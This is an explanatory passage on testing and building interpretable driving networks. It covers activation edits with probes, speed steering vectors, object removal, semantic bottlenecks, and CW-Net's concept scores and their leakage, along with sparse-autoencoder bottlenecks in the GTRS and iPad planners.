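A late signal would matter most if the plan depends on it. To test this, the researchers changed the model's prediction for one vehicle in an early layer, where 128 activations represent each vehicle:

*g*′ₒ = *g*ₒ + (α/|*S*|) Σₛ *w*ₗˢ

Here *g*ₒ holds the activations for the chosen vehicle *o*, and *w*ₗˢ is the probe's direction for "this vehicle will be in cell *l* at time *s*". The formula averages the directions over the |*S*| future times and adds the result, scaled by α, to *g*ₒ, leaving the other vehicles' activations unchanged. The researchers then used a second probe, on a later layer, to read the ego vehicle's planned positions.

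In one version of the test, they moved another vehicle's predicted path so that it overlapped the ego vehicle's, to see whether the plan would change to avoid a collision. In the other, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. They labelled 100 scenes per model and discarded unsuitable ones, such as those with only one vehicle.

| Model | Conflict introduced | Error corrected | All cases |
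|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned driver | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The decoded plan changed in 61 to 64% of cases. The type of change varied by model. The cloned driver changed route in 20 of the 23 cases where it should have, but sped up in only 4 of 15. SMART slowed down in 8 of 9 cases. SMART's counts by type add up to 34 of 50, not the 33 of 51 in the table. In two SMART scenes, correcting the other vehicle's path sent the decoded plan in the wrong direction.

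The edit changes one vehicle's activations and the second probe reads the ego vehicle's plan, so the effect must pass through the network's own layers. The effect is therefore reasonable evidence that information about other vehicles influences what those layers encode about the ego vehicle's future.

Whether it influences the driving is unknown, because nobody measured the path the car would have taken. The second probe is open to the same doubt as the first, since it may read a plan from activations that the final layers ignore. Its 12.5-metre cells are also coarse. A lane change moves a car sideways by about 3.5 metres, which may not take it into another cell, so the probe can miss a real change of plan or mistake a tiny shift across a cell boundary for one.

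The claim that correcting a prediction improves the plan depends on very few scenes. The 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 72% for 8 successes in 16, and about 29% to 77% for 7 in 13. Even 5 successes in 5 are compatible with a true success rate of 57%. The paper also leaves out the value of α, so readers can't tell how far the edits pushed the activations from their normal range.

A comparison with arbitrary edits would help most. Jeon and colleagues show a few scenes in which they gave the other vehicle a random destination. In some, the plan stayed the same, but in one it turned into a zigzag. They give no counts, so it is unclear how often an arbitrary edit changes the plan.

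### Judging an edit by what the network then does

The method came from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. The study is also a good example of the missing comparison. For each square, its probes could decode the direction from which the player would next step onto it, or the direction in which the player would next push a box off it.

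They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. Using *g*′ = *g* + *w*, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and its vector for a direction of travel to the start of the long one, then let the network play. They counted an edit as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with vectors from random probes, scaled to a similar length.

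| Layer | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: random | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked about 30% of the time in most of these tests, though the rate varied widely between probes. A success rate of 56% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the network uses the direction the probe found, but 98.8% is hard to explain unless it does. The driving models' rates of 61 to 64% could occur whether or not the network uses the direction, and only a comparison with random edits in the same scenes could show which is true.

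Among studies of driving networks, the one by Gagvani and colleagues comes closer to this standard because it measures the effect in the planner's own output. They trained sparse autoencoders on the single token from which their planner proposes its paths. They raised one feature at a time, rebuilt the token, and measured how much more sharply the vehicle would brake on the chosen path.

Gagvani and colleagues also edited the camera images, turning green lights red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, while keeping the route and past motion fixed. In one example, turning a light red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. If a feature rises when a pedestrian appears and the network uses it to brake, raising that feature directly should also cause braking. The effects of editing the image and of raising the feature had matching signs in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance,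 and their correlation was only 0.172. They acknowledge that some features that respond to the image don't reliably cause braking.

Their clusters of features show why such a check is necessary. Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, which identified the route (left, right or straight on) with 98.3% accuracy and separated slow from fast driving. These results are less impressive because the planner receives both the route and the past motion as inputs. When the researchers combined images with different routes and motion histories, the image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, the route for 26.1% and the past motion for 24.0%. A further 18.5% came from the image in combination with the other two.

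A convincing test for a driving network would have the ego vehicle follow the edited plan in a simulator. The researcher would add the direction for "the car on the left will cut in", at a strength taken from real cut-ins. The ego vehicle should then slow or leave room, and random directions of the same length should seldom have that effect. Subtracting the direction during a real cut-in should make the ego vehicle respond less. Gagvani and colleagues used only recorded scenes, which can't show these effects.

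### Turning speed up and down

The clearest measurements of how far an output follows an edit come from networks that forecast traffic but don't drive. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) studied three transformers, Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. They predict where a road user will go, using road users' past movements, a map and traffic lights.

They sorted motion into categories with everyday names. Speed could be low (below 25 km/h), moderate (up to 50 km/h), high or backwards. Acceleration could be speeding up, slowing down or constant, and direction could be left, right, straight or stationary. They also labelled the type of road user, such as a vehicle or a pedestrian. Linear probes read all four features well. The networks receive speed and acceleration as inputs, so the edits are more informative than the probes.

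Taş and Wagner built what they call a control vector for speed. They computed the differences between the activations for slow and fast road users and reduced them to a single direction with principal component analysis. They then added this vector, multiplied by a strength τ, to the activations for every past time step. This is the same kind of edit as before, but the direction comes from differences between examples instead of a probe's weights.

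They also built a version with a sparse autoencoder, which converted both sets of activations into its features. They found the main direction in which the two sets of features differed and used the autoencoder's decoder to turn it back into a vector of the original length. The network runs without the autoencoder, and the edit takes only about a millisecond.

For RedMotion on Waymo data, the forecast speed followed τ closely over a range of ±50%. With the autoencoder's vector, τ = −50 lowered the forecast speed by roughly 50%. The correlation between τ and the change in speed was 0.993, compared with 0.988 for the plain vector, and *R*² rose from 0.969 to between 0.984 and 0.986. The improvement is small, and part of the gain in *R*² may come from the units of τ. Another autoencoder's vector had a correlation of 0.991 but an *R*² of −0.057, because much smaller values of τ produced the same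 effect.

A smooth response in both directions is much better evidence than just any change in the plan, because random damage to the activations would be unlikely to slow a car by 50% at one setting and speed it up by 50% at the opposite one. The forecasts also remained plausible. When Taş and Wagner halved the future speeds in the test recordings, an edit with τ = −50 cut the average error of the best of six forecasts from 3.27 to 1.17 metres, and fewer forecasts overlapped with other road users. However, they knew which strength to use because they had created the change in speed themselves.

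It is less certain that the vector represents speed alone. The vectors for speed, acceleration and road-user type (from pedestrian to vehicle) lie about 7 to 12 degrees apart. The autoencoder's vectors for speed and type are 7.8 degrees apart, so moving one unit along the first also moves 0.99 units along the second. Increasing the "speed" may therefore amount to making the road user more like a car, which would also move faster. Direction is a separate axis, but adding a strong "right" to a car that was turning left unexpectedly produced a forecast in which the car stood still, perhaps because the two turns cancelled out.

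The method also worked much less well on another dataset, Argoverse 2. A speed probe for RedMotion was still right 75.3% of the time there, compared with 94.5% on Waymo data, but the control vector could not lower the forecast speed by more than 3%. Taş and Wagner take this as a sign that an edit needs well-separated activations.

### Taking an object out of the input

Removing an object from the input avoids some of these difficulties, because the network computes all its own activations and no one has to choose a direction or a strength. Like NVIDIA's pixel-shifting test, this changes the input and measures the effect on driving. Jeon and colleagues deleted a random share of the other vehicles from 10,000 new scenes. When they deleted all of them, both the cloned and the reinforcement-learning driver left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving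 should have been easier. Performance fell less in models trained on more scenes.

The researchers infer that the models partly depend on the presence of other vehicles for the wrong reasons, since the training scenes nearly always contain several. An empty road may also be so unfamiliar that the layers behave unpredictably, much as they do when an internal edit is too large. Deleting only vehicles that can't affect the ego vehicle, such as those far behind it, would keep the scene ordinary and test more directly whether the models depend on other vehicles spuriously.

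An edit to a single layer can miss backup pathways, which carry the same information by another route. Suppose *u* and *v* are both 1 when the car ahead is braking, and the planned speed is 12 − 6 × max(*u*, *v*) metres per second. Setting *u* to 0 leaves the speed at 6, and so does setting *v* to 0. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but setting both to 0 raises the speed to 12. Deleting the car from the input would also set both to 0. Real networks have routes like these, such as the radar features that bypass the top-down grid in TransFuser v6.

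The scene can also contain backup cues. If a pedestrian crosses in front of a queue of stationary cars, deleting her may not change the plan, because the car still has to stop for the queue. The network might still have braked for her on an empty road. PlanT 2.0 showed the opposite problem when it ignored the roadworks sign once the cones were gone. A researcher therefore has to remove cues both separately and together.

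Doing both tests on the same scene narrows down the explanations:

| Object removed from input | Object's direction subtracted in one layer | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Plan changes | Plan changes | The network uses the object, and this direction probably carries some of the effect |
| Plan changes | Plan stays the same | A backup pathway, the wrong direction or too weak an edit |
| Plan stays the same | Plan changes | Another cue in the scene replaces the object, or the edit disturbed something else |
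| Plan stays the same | Plan stays the same | The object doesn't matter in this scene, or backups hide its effect in both tests |

When only the first test changes the plan, the researcher can run the network once with the car ahead and once without it, then copy one layer's activations from the second run into the first. This needs no probe, and the network itself produced the copied values. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* copies activations in this way to test whether those at one place are enough to produce the effect. If copying a whole layer changes the plan but subtracting the probe's direction there doesn't, the layer probably carries the information in a form the probe missed. If copying the layer has no effect either, the information must reach the planner by a route that bypasses that layer.

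## Training networks whose layers can be read

Probing and editing both start from a finished network, in which nobody chose what the activations would mean. Engineers can instead choose the meanings first and train a layer to match them. Read-out heads only partly do this, because the planner may bypass the images they produce. A stricter design passes all information through the readable layer, so that later layers have to use the named quantities.

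### One category per channel

A semantic bottleneck is a narrow layer in which each channel stands for one category. *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2019) introduced the idea, using a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on.

The researchers took a trained network and, at a point where it had thousands of channels, inserted a "bottleneck" layer with only a few dozen. They used labelled images to train each new channel to detect one concept, such as a material or a part of an object. The later layers then had to label the street scene using only those channels. If the network labels a patch of pavement as a car, an engineer can look at the bottleneck and may find, for example, that the "wheel" channel responded to a manhole cover.

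This reduced performance only slightly. Losch and colleagues report that the network still labelled street scenes about as well as the best networks of the time, even though it had lost nearly all its channels at that point in the network.

A follow-up, *Semantic Bottlenecks* (2020), also tested a version without concept labels, which pushes each position towards a single active channel. One way to do this is to divide the channels' scores by a small number before applying softmax. Softmax normally turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Dividing the scores by 0.2 first changes the shares to 99.3%, 0.7% and almost nothing. With both kinds of bottleneck, the paper's measure of how well single channels match single concepts rose up to sixfold. In the unlabelled version, though, someone still has to work out what each channel detects, and some channels may not match any category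 people have a word for.

These networks label pixels and don't drive. A planner that took its input from such a layer would receive categories and their positions in the image, but no channel would be meant for the speed of the car ahead. The engineers would have to add one, and do the same for anything else the planner needs that isn't on the list.

### Sparse and local feature maps

*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) adds terms to the training loss that make each feature map sparse (few active cells) and local (those cells are close together). The active cells then indicate which parts of the image contribute to the driving command, though the method doesn't assign names to channels.

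A simple loss of this kind is

*L* = *L*_drive + λ₁ Σ *a*ᵢ + λ₂ Σ *a*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − *c*)² / Σ *a*ᵢ

where *L*_drive is the error in the driving command, *a*ᵢ is the activation at position *p*ᵢ (zero or more, after a ReLU), and *c* is the average position weighted by activation. The second term penalises the total activation and the third penalises its spread. Consider two maps with five cells in a row:

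| Map | Activations | Total | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Two patches | 2, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 4 | 4 |

The penalty on the total is the same for each map, and only the penalty on spread is lower for the first. However, if there is a pedestrian at each kerb, a channel that detects both has a high spread, so training with the spread penalty may divide "pedestrian" between a left-hand channel and a right-hand one. Training can also halve the penalty on the total without changing the output or making the map any sparser, by halving a layer's activations and doubling the next layer's weights. Designers therefore have to fix the scale of the activations.

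Mirzaie and Rosenhahn tested their network in CARLA and report no loss in driving performance. With a single camera, it completed more of its routes and committed fewer infractions than leading entries on the CARLA leaderboard. More interpretable maps were also associated with fewer infractions. The network may have driven better because it attended to fewer irrelevant regions, but penalties on activations often help networks cope with new scenes for reasons unrelated to readability. As with PilotNet's overlay, a compact patch over a parked car could still represent either the car or merely the edge of the drivable road.

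### How CW-Net scores a path

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, an attempt by MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional to put named concepts inside a driving network. *Nature* published a later version of the work on 2 September 2026.

CW-Net starts with a trained planner whose earlier layers summarise the surroundings and whose last layer scores possible trajectories. It freezes the earlier layers and replaces the last one with a concept classifier and a new scoring layer. The classifier turns the summary into a score for each named concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The scoring layer uses these concept scores to rank the trajectories. The car follows the highest-ranked trajectory while a display shows the concept scores.

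According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained the classifier on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained CW-Net to reproduce the original planner's decisions, an aim that may conflict with matching the labels.

An invented example with three concepts shows how the new layers could choose between trajectories. The concept scores here differ from one trajectory to another so that the scoring layer can tell the trajectories apart. The weights are −5 for approaching a stopped vehicle, −6 for being close to a cyclist and 3 for making progress.

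| Trajectory | Stopped vehicle | Cyclist | Progress | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −2.1 |
| Brake | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.3 |
| Pull out | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −2.6 |

The car brakes because −1.3 is the highest sum. To check whether the stopped vehicle was the reason, an engineer can set that column to zero. "Carry on" then scores 2.4 and "Brake" scores −0.3, so the car would drive on. This edit is much easier to interpret than adding a probe's direction to an ordinary layer, because the scoring layer is known to use these numbers and the engineer doesn't have to guess a direction.

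Tomov (2026), a senior author of the CW-Net paper who works at Motional, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that adding CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1% in a comparison with leading planners. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes from the paper's supplementary results that the classifier was imperfect. A high score for "approaching stopped vehicle" therefore means the planner is treating the scene that way, but there may be no vehicle there.

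### A cone, some parked cars and a cyclist

The team ran CW-Net on a private track in a Motional test car with a safety driver. Motional used an earlier, experimental planner that Tomov describes as competitive but with "notable gaps". The tests were therefore likely to reveal faults, and they can't show how often CW-Net would help with a planner that has fewer faults.

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The display instead showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone.

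Removing the cone was a good test of the driver's explanation because it showed that the car would stop without one. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation. Tomov attributes the imaginary vehicle to the planner's past training data, but something else at that spot could have triggered it, such as a shadow, a map error or a stray laser reading. Forcing the stopped-vehicle score to zero would have shown whether that score caused the stop. Finding out why the score was high would have required examining the earlier, frozen layers, which CW-Net does not label.

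The car also made unexpected stops near parked cars. For these stops, Kenny and colleagues used a parallel version of CW-Net, in which the original planner chooses the trajectory and the concept scores appear alongside. The scores may well have described the situation correctly, but they didn't cause the stops, so they are no better evidence of why the planner stopped the car than the output of a probe or a read-out head.

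The third case was the most serious. The car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver reasonably assumed that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" was low. The Rundown explains that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to take cyclists as input. The planner kept choosing trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup braking system overrode them when the car got too close.

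The driver became more cautious around the cyclist after seeing the low score, before anyone had worked out the cause. This is the best evidence that the display could be useful. Without it, a driver can't tell whether the planner is stopping for cyclists or a backup system is catching the planner's mistakes, until the backup fails.

As with a failed probe, though, a low score wouldn't always mean that the planner has no information about a cyclist. Here the team could find out by checking the planner's inputs. If those inputs include cyclists, the team would also need to probe the frozen layers.

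### Whether people predicted the car better

Two online studies tested whether the concept scores help people anticipate what a car will do. The first involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The second compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering, and included 99 participants after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. The researchers report that people in both studies predicted the car's behaviour better with the explanations, and that this held for surprising events in the second study.

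Comparing the explanations with speed and steering was sensible, because almost any extra information might help someone guess what a car will do next. MIT News calls the improvement significant, which means it is unlikely to be due to chance, but not necessarily that it was large. The first study included only nine experts, too few to show much about whether experts benefit more or less than other people.

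The recordings in the second study came from public roads in Las Vegas. The Rundown reports that a person was driving the car at the time, so the planner wasn't responsible for its movements. A score such as "approaching stopped vehicle" could have helped participants simply by drawing their attention to something on the road. The study is good evidence that concept labels improve situational awareness, but weaker evidence that they help people spot a planner's mistakes. The case of the cyclist on the track is more relevant to spotting mistakes, though it was a single case with a trained driver.

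Neither study tested whether people would take over in time. According to The Rundown, the project's website describes CW-Net as a proof of concept tested with one type of planner and in few scenarios. The website also says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display would have to avoid distracting them.

### When a score carries more than its name

Motional and MIT call the explanations causally faithful. Tomov says that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, and the car can report which one. The cyclist case is a counterexample, because the backup system braked and no concept triggered it. The claim can only apply to the planner's choices, and only in the version where the concept scores feed the scoring layer.

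Part of the claim is clearly right for those choices. The decision passes through the concept scores, so changing a score changes what the scoring layer receives. A probe doesn't guarantee that the decision depends on the information it reads. But a concept score can cause a decision even if its name doesn't accurately describe what it measures.

Suppose there is a stopped vehicle ahead, and the score *c* for "approaching stopped vehicle" is 0.90 when the next lane is occupied and 0.95 when it is free. The scoring layer compares overtaking with braking by computing 40*c* − 37, and the car overtakes if the result is positive. The result is −1 when the lane is occupied, so the car brakes, and 1 when it is free, so the car overtakes. The display shows a confident "approaching stopped vehicle" in both cases, so a viewer can't see that the free lane changed the decision.

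Researchers call this leakage and have studied it in concept bottleneck models, the wider family of networks that predict named concepts first and base their output on them. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that the concept scores in such networks encode information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious remedies did not fully remove it. They concluded that explanations based on the scores can mislead.

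Rounding every score to 0 or 1 is one such remedy. In the example above, it would erase the difference between 0.90 and 0.95. A classifier could still leak information through its mistakes, such as outputting "close to cyclist" on an empty road because that makes the scoring layer choose a slower trajectory. Training only on the concept labels, and not on the final decision, avoids rewarding such mistakes, though some accidental leaks may remain.

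Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) argue in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage improves performance because the list of concepts is incomplete and because the classifier treats the concepts as unrelated. They therefore use yes-or-no concepts, predict them one after another so that each can depend on those before it, and add a separate unnamed channel for whatever the list leaves out. Their networks performed about as well as leaky ones, and the concepts were much more accurate.

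An engineer could measure how much a planner relies on the unnamed channel by switching it off and seeing how much the driving changed. But with this channel, Motional could no longer claim that the planner acts only on named concepts, and if the driving changed a lot, the display would be leaving out much of what influences the driving.

CW-Net replaces the original planner's rich summary of the scene with a list of named concepts, and it drives almost as well. Perhaps the list covers nearly everything the planner needs, or the classifier's scores may carry extra information. Training CW-Net to copy the original planner would encourage this if it also adjusts the classifier. Replacing the scores with the true labels would help to tell these explanations apart. If the car then drove much worse, the scoring layer must have relied on something else in the scores. Probing the scores for a quantity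 not on the list, such as the speed of the car ahead, would also help.

### A bottleneck without names

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) adds a different kind of readable layer to two already trained planners, GTRS and iPad, without changing their weights. Both planners score many candidate trajectories and choose the best. Motzkus and Bernhard trained sparse autoencoders on the layer just before the scoring, which has one list of activations for each candidate. They then gave the scoring step the autoencoder's approximation instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder's features determine the decision, as CW-Net's concept scores do. However, the features have no names until somebody works out what they respond to.

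The approximations were close, but closer ones did not reliably drive better. The table shows some versions for GTRS, which keep only the strongest features for each candidate. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and combines measures such as collisions, staying on the road and progress.

| Features (active at once) | Variation reproduced | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | – | 0.524 |
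| 64 (16) | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 (32) | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 (64) | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 (128) | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The version with 128 features reproduced 98.1% of the variation, but losing the other 1.9% lowered the driving score by a fifth. The version with 1,024 features drove better than the original planner, although nobody had tried to improve the planner. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the version with 256 features for GTRS because it made the car's own speed, acceleration and route command easiest to find in single features. Larger autoencoders spread these quantities across more features and were more likely to memorise particular recordings.

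The researchers named the features by looking at the scenes that activated each one most strongly and at which parts of the image contributed. Several features responded to a car ahead and differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour, but nobody fitted a probe for distance to them. GTRS receives two time steps joined into one wide image, and two other features marked the same leading car, one at each time step. Together they could help the planner measure speed, but they may only separate the left half of the image from the right.

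A strong activation is a poor sign of what drives a decision. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the chosen trajectory, which went straight on. The planner had detected that a left turn was possible but scored it lower.

GTRS has a separate scoring head for each driving rule, so the researchers could test which features affect which rule. They set one feature at a time to its average value and measured how much each head's score changed:

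*I* = average of |*f*(*z*) − *f*(*z* with feature *i* at its average)|

Here *z* is the list of features and *f* is one head. Features for a car ahead affected the collision heads, as they should, and more strongly for trajectories that would run into the car. They also affected the head for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard infer that GTRS partly uses the car in front to predict whether it is obeying the lights, because cars often queue at junctions. A planner that does this could make a wrong prediction at a red light when its car is first in the queue.

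The inference is plausible, but the method may exaggerate the effect. It keeps a link if the change is large compared with the biggest change in the same head. If no feature moves the traffic-light score by more than 0.001, a feature that moves it by 0.0008 looks as important as one that moves a collision score by 0.4 out of a possible 0.5. The planner's real record doesn't show whether the effect is exaggerated, because GTRS with the autoencoder already scored 0.9987 for obeying lights. Adding and removing the leading car at the same red light would be a more direct test.

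iPad found that removing the rear camera's image left the network's features unchanged. The planner's output also had no measurable gradient with respect to that camera, so small changes to its pixels did not measurably affect the output. The tests suggest that the network had learned to ignore the rear camera, which an engineer would not discover from the list of inputs alone. The researchers suspect that other planners trained on the same collection of drives, NAVSIM, may also ignore it.

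Motzkus and Bernhard also recommend building scoring heads that score violations. The traffic-light head instead gives its highest score when there is no traffic light, so a high score means the planner found no evidence of a violation. Methods that trace which features raised a score work badly on such a head, because there may be no features to trace. If the head scored violations, these methods could trace a high score to a particular red light, and the planner could subtract that score afterwards.

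Finally, they tried to correct GTRS without retraining it. They set three features to zero, one because it had a negative influence on several heads and two because they were closely related to it.

| Measure (higher is better) | Autoencoder unchanged | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Stays on drivable road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
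| Keeps a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The edited planner drove more cautiously and made less progress, but it beat the original planner's score of 0.524 by 0.096. That is a large gain for a change that needs no new training. However, the unedited autoencoders already ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 depending only on their size, so the score is sensitive to small disturbances in this layer. Repeatedly removing three features at random would show how unusual the gain is. The researchers also selected the features by their influence on the scores and didn't establish what the main one represents, so they may have removed a flaw from the planner without identifying it.
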